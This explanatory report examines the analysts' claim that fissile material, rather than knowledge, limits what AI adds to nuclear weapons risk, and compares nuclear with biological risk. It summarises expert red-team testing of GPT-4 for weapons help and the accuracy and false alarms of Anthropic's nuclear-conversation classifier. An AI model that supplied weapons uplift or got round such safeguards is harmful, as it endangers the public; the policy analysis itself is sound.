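# Why nonproliferation analysts say materials, not knowledge, limit what AI adds to nuclear weapons risk

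## What the claim says and who makes it

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to any group outside government. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and treaties, export controls and international inspections have helped keep the number that low. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, nonproliferation specialists have also had to consider whether an artificial intelligence system that will explain almost anything to anyone could help a tenth state or a terrorist group build a bomb.

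Many nonproliferation analysts say AI would do very little to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, because materials, not knowledge, limit the spread of these weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial programme. A language model can explain physics, write code and summarise documents, but it cannot produce the material or build the plant. The basic ideas behind a weapon have been in print for decades, yet few states have built one. On this view, explaining those ideas better removes only a small obstacle.

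### Fissile material and the stages of a programme

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of an element that differ in mass. The isotope usable in a weapon makes up less than one per cent of it. Isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so raising that share takes a demanding industrial process called enrichment. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and extracting it from the highly radioactive used fuel requires chemical separation, called reprocessing.

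In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article on what AI governance can learn from nuclear history, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear controls work because of these physical inputs, since few states could ever enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on an industrial scale. They add that enriching to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. That second claim is too simple, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a lower level in the same kind of plant, and France reprocesses used fuel commercially. A state can legally own much of the relevant industry under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect any diversion of nuclear material.

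Material is also only part of a weapons programme. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, the fullest statement of the claim, divide the path to any nuclear, biological or chemical weapon into five stages:

- research and development, from basic science to pilot-scale work;
- acquisition of source materials, equipment and production infrastructure;
- production, where the programme scales up;
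- weaponisation, which turns the material into a usable weapon;
- delivery to a target.

A proliferator, meaning a state or group trying to acquire such a weapon, has to master all five. For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka say the fundamental difficulty is acquiring and processing fissile material, and they judge that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme.

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, divides the nuclear path into more steps, from uranium mining through enrichment, reactor operation and reprocessing to the manufacture of the weapon itself. (LLMs are large language models; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Stewart observes that each step is unique and takes significant scientific and engineering know-how. This is in tension with the claim that materials, not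 knowledge, are the limit, because if every step towards the material calls for know-how, then knowledge is part of what makes the material scarce.

### Three things that "knowledge" can mean

The awkwardness comes from the word "knowledge". The slogan is plausible for design information, which is knowledge of how a weapon works that one person can write down and another can read. Stewart asks whether a language model has a distinct new role or merely repackages what a user could find online. In Stewart's view, a model that lists the steps, equipment and expertise for a production process mostly fails that test, because books and websites probably contain the same lists. Bajema and Zarka add that weapons programmes solved many of the scientific and engineering problems long ago by conventional methods, so a newcomer has little reason to want a novel solution. They allow that AI might lower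 the knowledge barrier for some aspects of weapon design, but even with a better design, a proliferator would still need fissile material to build a weapon.

Producing weapons material also takes engineering knowledge. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack a plant that can turn it into something usable in a weapon, and people who can build and run the plant. An AI system that made those people more productive would lower the material barrier without producing any material itself. Stewart describes two ways this could happen: a model might help a user diagnose technical faults, or write the code that simulates a process. In early 2024 Stewart thought that models were not yet capable of functional engineering design, but warned that such limits could disappear quickly. That judgement about limits was based on GPT-4 and an image generator that filled its pictures with gibberish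 text, so it is now much more dated than the two routes.

Bajema and Zarka themselves accept that AI can help to optimise enrichment, and others go further. In the subtitle of *AI and Atoms*, Jingjie He (2023) describes AI as "revolutionizing" nuclear material production. Allison and Herzog (2025) challenge the claim most directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in *Risk Analysis*. They describe a race between technologies that enable proliferation and technologies that detect it, and argue that AI speeds up the enabling side through "knowledge substitution" while making traditional monitoring harder. If they are right, a shortage of knowledge was limiting proliferation to some degree.

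Bajema and Zarka also discuss tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. They include in it the judgement that comes from repeated trial and error and the ability to improvise when something goes wrong. They write that AI can record some of what experts know and suggest fixes, but cannot replace people with hands-on training.

Stewart's 2024 framework was more cautious, leaving open whether a language model can hold and pass on tacit knowledge and calling for much more work on the question. By 2026 Stewart's position was reportedly firmer. According to Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Stewart told a webinar that AI would not help states to develop weapons they could not otherwise build, because it cannot "magic up" fissile material and there is no evidence that language models transfer the tacit knowledge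 that weaponisation requires. This account is second-hand and misspells the names of two other speakers, so its wording may not be exact. The webinar appears to be a February 2026 briefing by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), since UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) lists Stewart on a panel with the same people.

Only one of those two reasons, the one about fissile material, concerns materials. The other concerns tacit knowledge, and it assumes that a lack of knowledge does stop programmes. Stewart, Bajema and Zarka therefore defend a broader claim than the slogan, namely that the obstacles that matter are the ones nobody can remove by sending text. This position is stronger but more vulnerable to change. Fissile material will remain a physical substance whatever happens in computing, whereas "no evidence" of tacit transfer describes only the research so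 far. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that robotics and more capable models could erode the need for hands-on skill.

### Who is trying to build the weapon

How reassuring the claim is depends on the proliferator. Analysts use "uplift" to mean the ability an actor gains from AI compared with the tools already available. Bajema and Zarka use the term only for help to less skilled actors, and call it "raising the ceiling" when AI helps actors who are already capable.

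A lone novice has no material, no plant and no colleagues. Experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. The novice would also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. The claim is safest in this case but not very informative, because a lone novice was never likely to build nuclear weapons.

Terrorist groups may have money and members, but they lack the industry needed to make a nuclear weapon. The European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, rates the chance of such a group acquiring the means to make one as low, because the work demands both resources and sophisticated technical knowledge. It therefore treats knowledge as a limit too. It also notes that a state sponsor could supply materials or expertise. If a sponsor supplied fissile material, it would remove the obstacle that the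 materials argument relies on, and the remaining difficulty would be mostly a matter of skill. Pan and Cheng (2025) raise a separate concern, about access to AI models, in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. They point out that the Chinese model DeepSeek is cheap to train, runs on local hardware and is open for anyone to modify, and they think such models could help non-state groups.

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter call the fear about terrorists and technically weak states the "bomb in a cave". They consider this fear legitimate, especially for synthetic biology, but do not want it to define the field.

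A state just starting out can put engineering advice from AI to use where a terrorist group cannot, because a government can license a site, train engineers and spend ten years on the job. Bajema and Zarka tend to treat less capable states and non-state groups together, reasoning that both would have to rely on public chatbots and off-the-shelf tools. The two may well be alike in how they use software.

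A state with an advanced civil nuclear programme already has reactors and trained staff, and perhaps an enrichment plant. Its treaty commitments and the inspectors who check them are the main barrier to its getting fissile material. Bajema and Zarka report that well-resourced states stand to gain most from AI, because they can build custom models on data that nobody else has. Shaw and colleagues call the material constraints "considerable", but add that AI could eventually help technically advanced proliferators past bottlenecks to weaponisation. These two statements are compatible if the first is about less advanced actors and the second about advanced ones. The materials argument is therefore least reassuring about the states closest to a weapon.

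### The authors and their institutions

The fullest statements of the claim come from a small group of analysts centred on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. Stewart directs the CNS office in Washington, and Bajema is a senior research associate there. Zarka works at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which CNS and the Austrian foreign ministry founded in 2010. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the Bajema and Zarka study.

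The same people have written for the field's two best-known magazines. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who all hold CNS posts, published their article in *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine. A month earlier, they and two CNS colleagues had written for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. That article, *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), set out principles that followed from a conference CNS had held in April at Asilomar, California. The similar views in a Vienna report, a UN briefing and these two American magazines come largely from one group of colleagues, so the outlets don't count as separate confirmations.

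The analysts in this circle do not all agree, however. Herzog, who co-wrote the strongest challenge to the claim, is a professor at CNS, which also hosted He as a visiting fellow. The "recent research" that Shaw and colleagues cite for the warning about advanced proliferators is Allison and Herzog's paper, so the doubts and the reassurance come from the same few people. CNS has not adopted the claim as an institution either. Stewart's framework carries a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the official position of CNS.

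Other organizations that write about AI and nuclear weapons mostly discuss different risks. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial by Arms Control Association head Daryl Kimball, is about states that already have the bomb and does not discuss whether AI could help anyone build one. The US, Chinese and Russian militaries are bringing AI into nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order a response. Kimball fears that AI will shorten the time for judgement, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine's analysis over their own. Kimball considers keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, since the nuclear-armed states have not agreed what it means. The editorial calls for a formal commitment to human control, technical talks on automated "firebreaks" against escalation, and independent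 audits.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has a similar focus. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) groups the risks into three categories: AI inside nuclear command systems, fears that AI will expose a state's retaliatory forces to a first strike, and AI-enabled conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces or their communications. One concern is that history offers very few nuclear crises from which a model could learn, which is dangerous because militaries may deploy the model in a command centre anyway. Bajema and Zarka make much the same observation about weapons development, where relevant data is scarce or classified, but they find the shortage reassuring.

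An earlier SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), deals with AI outside nuclear systems. They are concerned about entanglement, which means that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, missiles or command links. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared satellite could therefore look to its victim like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

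The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, works on both nuclear security and biology. Both projects featured on NTI's *AI & Tech* page concern AI and the life sciences, and a September 2026 NTI article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. None of these SIPRI and NTI publications states outright that materials, rather than knowledge, limit what AI can add, and neither institution's choice of subject is evidence that it endorses that claim. NTI's nuclear security study, by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), even lists an increased risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism among its findings. Its lead author, Douglas Shaw, also holds a post at CNS.

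## Why material, engineering and testing are said to be the limits

The case that AI adds little to nuclear risk rests on four premises about the world:

1. Basic design information has been public for decades.
2. Fissile material is scarce, and states guard it.
3. Producing that material takes organisations and tacit knowledge, which text does not supply.
4. Computer simulation does not replace physical testing.

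Analysts often add claims about AI models, such as that they make too many mistakes to be trusted with engineering. These claims need to be checked separately and more often, because models change much faster than enrichment plants.

### Design information has long been public

In the spring of 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them later. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever state might next want the bomb. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists and the committee overseeing them could communicate only in writing, so that no one's reactions would give anything away. The project took three years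 instead of the planned one. At the end, a veteran weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on roughly the scale of Hiroshima.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a paper on bomb design from public sources, and the physicist Freeman Dyson gave it an A. Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, recalls that the story alarmed a public that had not realised how few nuclear secrets remained, although Einstein and Oppenheimer had made the same point in the 1940s. Phillips wanted to prove a claim by Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer, that the lack of fissile material was the only real obstacle to a terrorist group building a crude bomb. Taylor therefore wanted governments to guard the material better. The materials argument was a warning in the 1970s, but analysts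 writing about AI mostly use it to reassure.

Neither exercise shows that just anyone could design a weapon. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore group did, the laboratory's James Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use Livermore's computers and library. Dyson later wrote that Phillips's sketch was too rough for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would explode. The US Energy Department still withholds the Livermore group's reading list and most of its conclusions, which suggests that some design information is still valuable. The general principles are public, but turning them into a credible design took unusual talent. An AI system that could stand in for a top physicist would supply some of that talent, which a library does not.

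The usual reply is that a design is not a bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, points out that the Livermore physicists did not build a bomb at all, and that design work is nothing compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a device.

### Fissile material is scarce, and states guard it

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that "about 90-plus per cent" of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into making nuclear material. The small remainder went into designing and building the bomb. Bunn considers making the material well beyond the ability of any plausible terrorist group.

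The figure measures only what the first programme spent, and that programme built several kinds of production plant at once because nobody yet knew which would work. A later state could copy the method that succeeded. Spending is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a programme that lacks the right people can fail at a cheap step.

The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) supports Bunn's ranking without relying on wartime budgets. Its committee found that the hardest step in making an improvised nuclear device is acquiring enough highly enriched uranium, and that groups outside government cannot build and run the plants that produce it.

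For terrorism, the main objection comes from the same two sources. Bunn told the committee that government studies in several countries had found it plausible that a well-organised group with the material in hand could make a crude weapon. The National Academies report also says that the expertise "may be within the reach" of such a group. The group could get the material through theft or a corrupt insider and would not need an enrichment plant, so the strength of the material barrier would depend on how well governments protect their stocks. Thirty-two countries and Taiwan have removed all the highly enriched uranium from their territory, but 22 countries still hold weapons-usable material, stocks of separated plutonium are growing, and the committee found that countries have not secured their excess material to the highest standard. The committee also wants security planners to consider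 how adversaries might use AI to gain access to the material.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information should eventually put uranium enrichment within reach of states, even developing ones, and that there is evidence this has already happened. Kemp studied the history of the gas centrifuge, which most proliferators have used to enrich uranium. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the study found that today's nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes from developing centrifuges.

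If Kemp is right, technical difficulty no longer explains why so few states have the bomb, and the reasons must be largely political: treaties, alliances, fear of getting caught, and most governments' lack of desire for one. AI might still add little, but only because the technical barrier was already low. This is less reassuring than the materials argument, because a government can decide to seek a bomb faster than it can build the industry to make one.

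### Production takes organisations and tacit knowledge

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made the classic statement of this premise in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons work. They concluded that if design work stopped and no younger generation learned it from the older one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the craft.

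Frank had said something similar at Livermore in the 1960s, telling officials that many people after the war believed in a secret of the atomic bomb that one country could pass to another on a few sheets of paper. Most technical people, Frank said, thought real understanding was much harder to pass on.

A programme also has to hold together as an organisation for years. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis writes that a nation would need more than the will to build a bomb. Its needs would include fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, and institutions capable of managing a very large construction project. AI can plausibly replace some of the computing and some of the physicists' time. It seems much less likely to replace a ministry that manages contractors,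 engineers and budgets for a decade. Bajema and Zarka add that AI itself creates organisational problems, because the people who can build advanced models rarely work in the same teams as nuclear engineers.

The best objection is that people may be able to put more tacit knowledge into words than scholars assumed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that, in biology, language models can put into words much of what makes a hands-on project succeed. Nuclear engineering may differ, but the definition that nuclear scholars use raises the same question. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's description of explicit knowledge as whatever people can store and copy "by impersonal means", such as documents and computer files. A model that answers follow-up questions every day for a year is impersonal,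 but it is much more like a colleague than a document is. Evidence from 1995 cannot settle how much of the gap between a document and a colleague such a model closes.

### Simulation does not replace physical testing

Bajema and Zarka warn that a design that works on a computer may fail in an experiment, because real equipment and conditions expose flaws that did not appear in the digital model. They describe nuclear processes as notoriously sensitive to small errors. On this view, AI can produce candidate designs very quickly, but a programme still needs slow physical tests to find out which of them work.

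Better modelling reduces the need for tests. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992 and relies heavily on simulation to maintain its arsenal. But its models draw on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, and a newcomer would have no such data.

The Livermore physicists' own judgement is stronger evidence against the premise. They considered their fission design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a far more powerful thermonuclear weapon without one. If they were right, a lack of testing limits how advanced a new nuclear state's arsenal can become, but does much less to stop it getting a first weapon. It matters even less to a terrorist group that would settle for a crude, unreliable weapon.

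### The expert survey

Evidence on how AI changes any of this is thin, so Bajema and Zarka consulted specialists. Over a year, they reviewed the literature, conducted interviews, held a workshop, and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Most of the core nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 answers each. The report presents its nuclear findings under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI helps a programme run better but does not make nuclear weapons attainable for actors who previously could not build them.

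The design results were more favourable to AI than that heading suggests. Most respondents agreed that predictive AI, which learns a narrow task from specialised data, could help with weapons design if a programme had good enough data. They expected less from generative AI such as chatbots, which they saw as a modest aid, and even less for specialised or classified designs. They also expected robotics and 3D printing to bring small gains in manufacturing, but had doubts about the most sensitive components. According to the appendix, AI has limited design value for advanced nuclear states, which perfected their designs long ago, but could help less experienced states sort through large bodies of technical information. For those states, AI might therefore improve access to design knowledge as well as efficiency.

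The survey is good evidence of what well-placed Western specialists believed in 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of what AI can do. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the project deliberately favoured people who advise governments. Its Pentagon sponsor is another possible source of bias, although an agency whose job is countering these weapons has no obvious interest in playing the threat down. A bigger problem is that the survey generated more than 200 pages of results, but the published report mostly says that "most respondents" agreed, without percentages, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity. When 20 people answer a question, each person accounts for five percentage points.

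### What "bottleneck" assumes

Help with design could still be harmful even if all four premises hold. Whether it is depends on how the steps combine, which a small example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a group has a 50% chance of producing a workable design and a 1% chance of getting fissile material, and everything else is certain to go well. If the steps are independent and the group must succeed at each, its overall chance is 50% × 1%, or 0.5%. If AI made the design step certain, the overall chance would double to 1%, even though material would be as scarce as before. If the overall chance instead depended only on the weakest step, it would be 1% with or without AI.

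| Invented case | Every step counts (product) | Only the weakest step counts |
|---|---|---|
| Design 0.5, material 0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Design raised to 1, material 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Design 0.5, material raised to 0.02 | 1% | 2% |

People who call fissile material a "bottleneck" assume something close to the right-hand column. This is reasonable for states, because the steps are not independent. A government that can enrich uranium already employs physicists and engineers, so by the time it has the material, its chance of managing a design is high and AI can do little to raise it. A terrorist group that steals material or receives it from a sponsor has not shown that it has such expertise. It could still fail at the design step, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps is the better model for that group.

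In the last row, doubling a very small chance of getting material doubles the total for both kinds of actor, so even slight help with getting material could outweigh a great deal of help with design.

### Claims about what models can do

The claim that chatbots are poor weapons advisers goes back to early 2023, when OpenAI let outside specialists test GPT-4 before its release. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed some of them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked safety training, and thought it was not "that scary". John Burden of Cambridge doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons, but worried that the model could shorten it. In its report, OpenAI described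 information as only one ingredient of proliferation and identified the main risk as the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert.

This was never strong evidence about nuclear weapons, because Kahn had concentrated on disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, and nobody rigorously compared GPT-4 with an ordinary search engine. The evidence is also more than three years old now, and is best read as a record of what experts thought about an early model.

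Bajema and Zarka rely partly on a related claim, that public chatbots often give plausible but false answers, especially where good data is scarce. This was a fair reason for doubt in 2025, but it is much weaker a year later, at least for calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, on topics from fluid flow to gravitation. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. It still scored 92% without internet access, which suggests that it had learned much of the published literature. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an openly downloadable model, got only about half right, so the result does not apply to every system that a proliferator might run privately.

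None of the 50 problems concerned weapons. Chandra and colleagues also stress that physicists have to build theories and choose the right questions as well as calculate, and that agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A model that calculates well may still give poor advice about a faulty machine it cannot inspect. But analysts can no longer dismiss AI help with nuclear physics by saying that chatbots get calculations wrong. This change does not affect the premises about material, organisations and testing, which never depended on models being weak.

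### Anthropic's nuclear classifier and the training-data objection

AI companies have treated nuclear information as potentially harmful. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a tool on 21 August 2025 for detecting conversations about nuclear weapons development. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs written so that it could be shared outside government. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and benign.

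On hundreds of artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. From those figures, about three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. In real use, worrying conversations are a tiny share of the total, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than real finds. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news, and a further review step that looked at flagged conversations together had to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

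In its account, Anthropic gives the classifier's detection rates but does not say whether Claude had ever given the NNSA's testers useful help. The classifier therefore shows that Anthropic and the agency thought the risk was worth guarding against, but not how large the risk was.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, is sceptical that general-purpose models will help people to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), published ten months before the classifier, calls this fear hypothetical and argues that it distracts from the surveillance and targeting for which militaries already want AI. It also claims that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If so, a model not trained on classified nuclear weapon designs could not reveal secret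 design information, and a filter on its conversations would have little to catch.

The technical claim is harder to defend in its broad form than it once was. *TheoPhysEval* tested models on problems whose answers were not known to be public at the time, and it notes that AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Khlaaf and colleagues could fairly reply that the physics problems mostly require adapting known methods to new cases. But participants in the Nth Country Experiment also worked from published physics towards a result they had not seen, and they succeeded without classified data. The objection is more convincing for details that come only from building and testing real weapons, because a model cannot repeat measurements it was never given, and calculation alone may not recover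 them.

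## Why biological weapons are ranked as the greater AI risk

The materials argument fits nuclear weapons far better than biological ones. A biological weapon uses a living organism or a toxin to cause harm, and the most feared kind would spread from person to person and start a pandemic. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to have only gradual effects in the nuclear field, but they call its effect on biological and chemical weapons over the next decade "potentially transformative".

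### Four differences between the weapons

Nuclear and biological weapons differ most in how tightly their starting materials are controlled. States guard and account for fissile material, while pathogens occur in nature and many laboratories handle them for ordinary medical reasons. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for *TIME*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) recall that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into an office building beside the West Wing to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had provided the recipe. It is far from certain that someone could assemble them properly, but nobody could have brought the equivalent nuclear materials to the briefing.

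Biology has some material controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, lists stronger screening of DNA orders and customers among its policy options. But these controls depend on many companies and laboratories, and looser control of material makes knowledge more valuable. In the earlier invented example, a group had a 1% chance of getting fissile material, and perfect help with design raised its overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. If the chance of getting the material were 20%, the same help would raise the overall chance from 10% to 20%.

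Biological weapons facilities are also harder to spot than nuclear ones. Building an enrichment plant takes years, during which inspectors and intelligence agencies may notice it, although states have hidden such plants. A laboratory doing harmful work can look much like one developing vaccines. Shaw and colleagues warn that the people who monitor biological risks may not know where to look until the work is well under way. They also think that combining AI with cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could make biological design feel like "an assisted workflow", though they add that engineering a pandemic would not be easy. Even so, advice that saves time helps a project more when it has no conspicuous plant to build.

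Much of biology is already digital and commercial, which gives AI more to work with. Biotechnology companies store genomes as data, and medicine and agriculture pay for better tools, whereas much of the data on nuclear weapons is classified and has no civilian market. The tools are also easy to get. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a study finding that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the leading tools, were fully open source. Another study they cite found any safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools. Bajema and Zarka note, however, that private companies hold a growing share of biological data, and that there is little data on turning an organism into a weapon because that work has few civilian uses.

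The last difference is verification. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear programmes, but the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has no comparable system. Shaw and colleagues expect this gap to matter much more as AI enters practical laboratory work, since a dangerous capability could emerge before anyone can say with confidence that a weapons programme exists. A state that learns something useful from AI is therefore less likely to get caught using it for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. The gap matters less for terrorists, who would not be inspected in either case.

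### How AI companies treat the two risks

AI companies have written more detailed rules for biological risk than for nuclear risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies biological and chemical capabilities as "tracked", which means the company measures them for each major release. It classifies nuclear and radiological capabilities as "research", a category for risks that need more study. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework does not specify which of these tests nuclear risk fails.

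OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the first as its foundation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains three reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently:

- the necessary information and expertise are considerable, and classified;
- there are physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment;
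- nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Only the second is the materials argument. The first concerns knowledge as a barrier, and the third concerns what the company can measure, which is a poor guide to the size of the risk. OpenAI also gives biology priority in testing because of its "higher potential severity", but the 2025 framework makes clear that the comparison is with chemical threats, not nuclear weapons.

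Other companies group these risks differently. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's policy as of 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities together, and Anthropic also built a nuclear classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) examines whether AI could help people acquire civilian nuclear material or sabotage facilities. Because the Forum is the industry's own body, its work shows that the leading companies have studied nuclear risk, though mostly as a separate subject.

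The *International AI Safety Report* has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear weapons, and doesn't explain why. Governments commissioned the series at a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts worked on the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, so the omission may reflect its scope more than a judgement that nuclear risk is small.

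The main finding on weapons in Bengio's report is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Herzog and colleagues open their June 2026 *Bulletin* article with nearly the same finding, which they attribute to "a major industry safety report". If they mean Bengio's report, their article adds no independent evidence for the finding. They use it to argue that companies usually learn of serious risks before governments do, but have often stopped short of restricting models that make them money. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and weapons specialists decide together which capabilities need limits.

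The April 2026 meeting at Asilomar was meant to start such a forum. CNS chose the site partly because scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technology. The second meeting is due in April 2027.

Failing to rule out that a model helps is a much weaker finding than showing that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 were similarly inconclusive. Testing cannot rule out nuclear help either, since OpenAI says the subject is impossible to study fully without classified information. OpenAI responded to the uncertainty with added safeguards in biology but with more research in the nuclear field. The physical barriers to a nuclear weapon are the best justification for this difference, so OpenAI's ranking relies on the materials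 argument more than its emphasis on testing suggests.

### How much AI helps with biology

Evidence that AI helps people with biological work has become stronger but is still mostly indirect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a company study in which people with access to a model without safeguards did substantially better on stand-in tasks than people with only the internet. Earlier such studies had found small effects or none. Researchers use stand-in tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, because a realistic experiment could break the law.

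These results come from 2025 or earlier, and research in this area goes out of date quickly. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that studies shaping policy in 2025 were published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) stated without qualification that language models provide "meaningful technical guidance" across the process of engineering pathogens.

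The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed were more doubtful. Most thought AI would help sophisticated actors go further but would not transform the risk from less skilled groups. Living organisms are unpredictable, laboratory technique takes practice, and a design still has to be turned into a working weapon. The survey summary calls AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The experts reached almost the same verdict on nuclear weapons, so the ranking of biological weapons as the greater risk looks less secure than the phrase "potentially transformative" implies.

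Another weakness of the comparison is that the survey sent respondents to the sections that matched their expertise, so many of those who judged biological risks probably did not judge nuclear ones. The ranking across the two fields therefore depends heavily on the method used to combine different specialists' answers.

Even so, a lack of tacit knowledge is probably a more important barrier in biology, where materials are less tightly controlled. If AI or laboratory robots eventually replaced hands-on skill, a would-be nuclear terrorist would still lack fissile material, while a would-be biological terrorist would no longer face one of the main remaining obstacles. That difference is enough to justify the ranking, even if AI has not yet removed the obstacle.

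### Whether anyone wants to use the weapon

Bajema and Zarka object that the focus on biology neglects intent. Information that could help someone cause biological harm has become easier to find over three decades, yet few groups outside government have moved from interest to action. Most prefer methods they already know, and conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control. Bajema and Zarka argue that ignoring intent has inflated fears about AI and biology and drawn attention away from nuclear and chemical risks.

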